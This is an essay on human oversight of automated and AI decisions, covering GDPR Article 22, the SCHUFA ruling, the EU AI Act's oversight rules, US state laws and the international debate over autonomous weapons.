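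One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

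Reviewers of AI outputs can end up in a similar position. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. When that many people make the same mistake, the approval process is probably at fault, but a company could still blame each tester.

Methnani and colleagues argue that *meaningful human control*, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, requires more than a person's presence. The system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, and investigators must be able to trace its actions to someone who understood and accepted their responsibility. A person who lacks information or controls only part of a system may not meet this standard.

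These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer who has no realistic chance of catching an error can't fairly be blamed for missing it. An organisation that wants to hold its reviewers answerable therefore has to give them the time, information and authority to catch errors.

### A chance to be heard

A system's accuracy is an average over many cases, but the person affected by a decision wants someone to consider her own case. She may know something that isn't in the file. HMRC's travel data, for instance, couldn't show that a family had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned by road. Hearing from people catches errors caused by such gaps. Many lawyers also think people have a right to be heard even when it won't change the result, because the state owes them reasons and a chance to answer.

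An explanation of the system's output isn't enough by itself to let someone contest a decision. Methnani and colleagues point out that doing so means asking whether the decision was correct and permissible, which can involve the fairness of the rule and the actions of other people and systems. Even if Michigan's software had given a claimant an accurate explanation of how it averaged her wages over the quarter, she would still have needed someone with the power to decide that averaging was wrong.

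Aziz Huq, an American legal scholar, questions whether any of this requires a human decision-maker. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, so a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. A machine could also make the initial decisions while a person hears appeals. This would cost much less than having a person review every case, and everyone who asked for a human hearing would get one.

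Few people ask for a review, as Michigan's appeals showed, and those who do may already have lost their income. A chance to respond before the decision takes effect, like the month HMRC now allows, helps only people who see the letter.

A language model might also hear an appeal, in which it could ask the claimant questions, read her new documents and change the original decision. If the purpose of a hearing is to correct errors, the model would be acceptable once it corrected them as well as a person does. Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing from a fellow citizen, who can understand what it means to lose a home, would object however well the model corrected errors.

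### Being judged or killed by a machine

The dignity argument is clearest in the case of killing. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross's summary of a meeting with outside experts, describes the argument that it matters how people are killed, as well as whether they are. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, said that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. This objection would apply even if a weapon killed only lawful targets, so making the weapon more accurate wouldn't meet it.

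A human soldier can also decide not to shoot someone he is legally allowed to kill, perhaps because he sees that the enemy is terrified and trying to get home. A weapon that attacks whenever its sensors match a description would still attack that person unless its designers had anticipated the situation. According to the ICRC's later document *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, delegating these decisions also diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon.

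Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a related case against autonomous weapons. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), summarises it as the claim that such weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect, in a way that accepted weapons don't. The reply argues that this difference is illusory. For example, an artillery crew firing at map coordinates 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the individual people it kills, yet few people think artillery violates their dignity in a way that rifles don't.

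A defender of the dignity argument could answer that the crew at least chose that place and moment. As the ICRC explains, someone who launches an autonomous weapon may know only that it will attack armoured vehicles of a certain kind, somewhere in a given area, over the next few hours. Landmines are similar, because the person who lays one doesn't know who will step on it. But this comparison helps the dignity argument only if landmines are wrong for the same reason, and many people object to them mainly because they kill civilians.

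The hardest objection is that refusing to use autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose human soldiers would kill ten civilians while capturing a town, and autonomous weapons would kill six. Without the weapons, four more civilians would die, and it's unclear why the manner of an enemy soldier's death should matter more than their lives. The ICRC replies in its report that claims of greater precision are contentious and depend on the circumstances, while concerns about dignity apply everywhere. The dispute over precision is a good reason to doubt the example's numbers, but it doesn't settle what an army should do if they are right.

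*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to civilian life. It proposes "red lines" against some high-stakes automated decisions even where people have nominally consented, because people who depend on a digital service often have no real choice. That concern is serious when an employer or a bank sets the terms, but weaker when a patient prefers an automated eye test today to seeing a specialist in six months.

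### Where the law requires a person

Laws more often require human involvement than set a maximum error rate. Even the EU AI Act's article on accuracy contains no figure. But under some of these laws, a person doesn't have to be involved until after the decision has taken effect.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

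Under one of these exceptions, a lender could refuse a loan automatically and involve an employee only if the applicant objected. In such cases, Article 22 guarantees the applicant a chance to be heard but does not require anyone to review the decision beforehand.

An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign every output. European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They don't ask organisations to measure how many errors the reviewer catches, so a reviewer with full authority who misses most errors could still satisfy the advice.

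In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a company that only supplies a score makes an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked for details of the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and said that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by saying that the lender made the decision, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

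It can be hard to tell how strongly a lender relies on a score. If a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores, its staff may be following the score without thinking, or they may be examining each case and usually reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out which by planting some wrong scores.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. A lender could then automate its decisions more easily, though applicants could still ask for a person to intervene.

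The United Kingdom has already dropped its general presumption against automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically, and keeps the stricter rules mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

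### Oversight before a decision takes effect

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's outputs and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't always require a human in the loop.

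The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. Those areas include many of the most likely uses.

Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16%, so the second checker prevents more than half of the remaining wrongful identifications. If each also rejects 5% of true matches, together they will reject nearly 10%. In practice, the second checker would help less, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another.

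The stated purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A much more accurate face-matching system would therefore weaken the case for having two people check each match, unless they are there because the police should never stop someone based only on a machine's output.

An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

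Some American states require human involvement only when a decision goes against someone. Under Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, a health insurer can't refuse care as medically unnecessary until its medical director has individually reviewed the refusal and exercised independent medical judgement. The insurer can still approve care automatically. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm to patients, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated. But a medical director with hundreds of refusals to review each week may do little more than confirm them. California's 2026 ban on letting AI alone decide to fire someone also applies to a decision that causes a person a serious loss.

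### Reliability and principle in the weapons debate

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Opponents of these weapons often agree that a person should stay involved, but for different reasons.

In early 2026, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for these weapons, which would also need proper oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. But he thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic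 had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable.

Better performance and suitable safeguards could therefore answer Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, but not his objection to the other use, mass surveillance of Americans, which he called incompatible with democratic values. A more capable system would make that problem worse, because his concern is that AI can assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

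The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to some autonomous weapons partly because of how they might perform and partly because it objects ethically to machines making life-and-death decisions. In May 2021, it recommended banning weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Developers could in principle avoid that ban by making a weapon more predictable. The ICRC also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly to protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A weapon that could reliably recognise these people would weaken that part of the case, but the ICRC said in a 2018 report that it was highly doubtful anyone could build one, because a person's status can change from one moment to the next. The ethical objection would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake.

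Larson (2026) reports in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that the ICRC doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Some existing systems shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for soldiers to respond. For weapons that attack only objects, the ICRC recommends limits on where, when and for how long they operate, and wants people to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

In August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general repeated their call for international rules on autonomous weapons. According to Larson, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts.

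A week of talks in Geneva that November ended without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

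The countries agreed instead to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding and report back in 2028. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.
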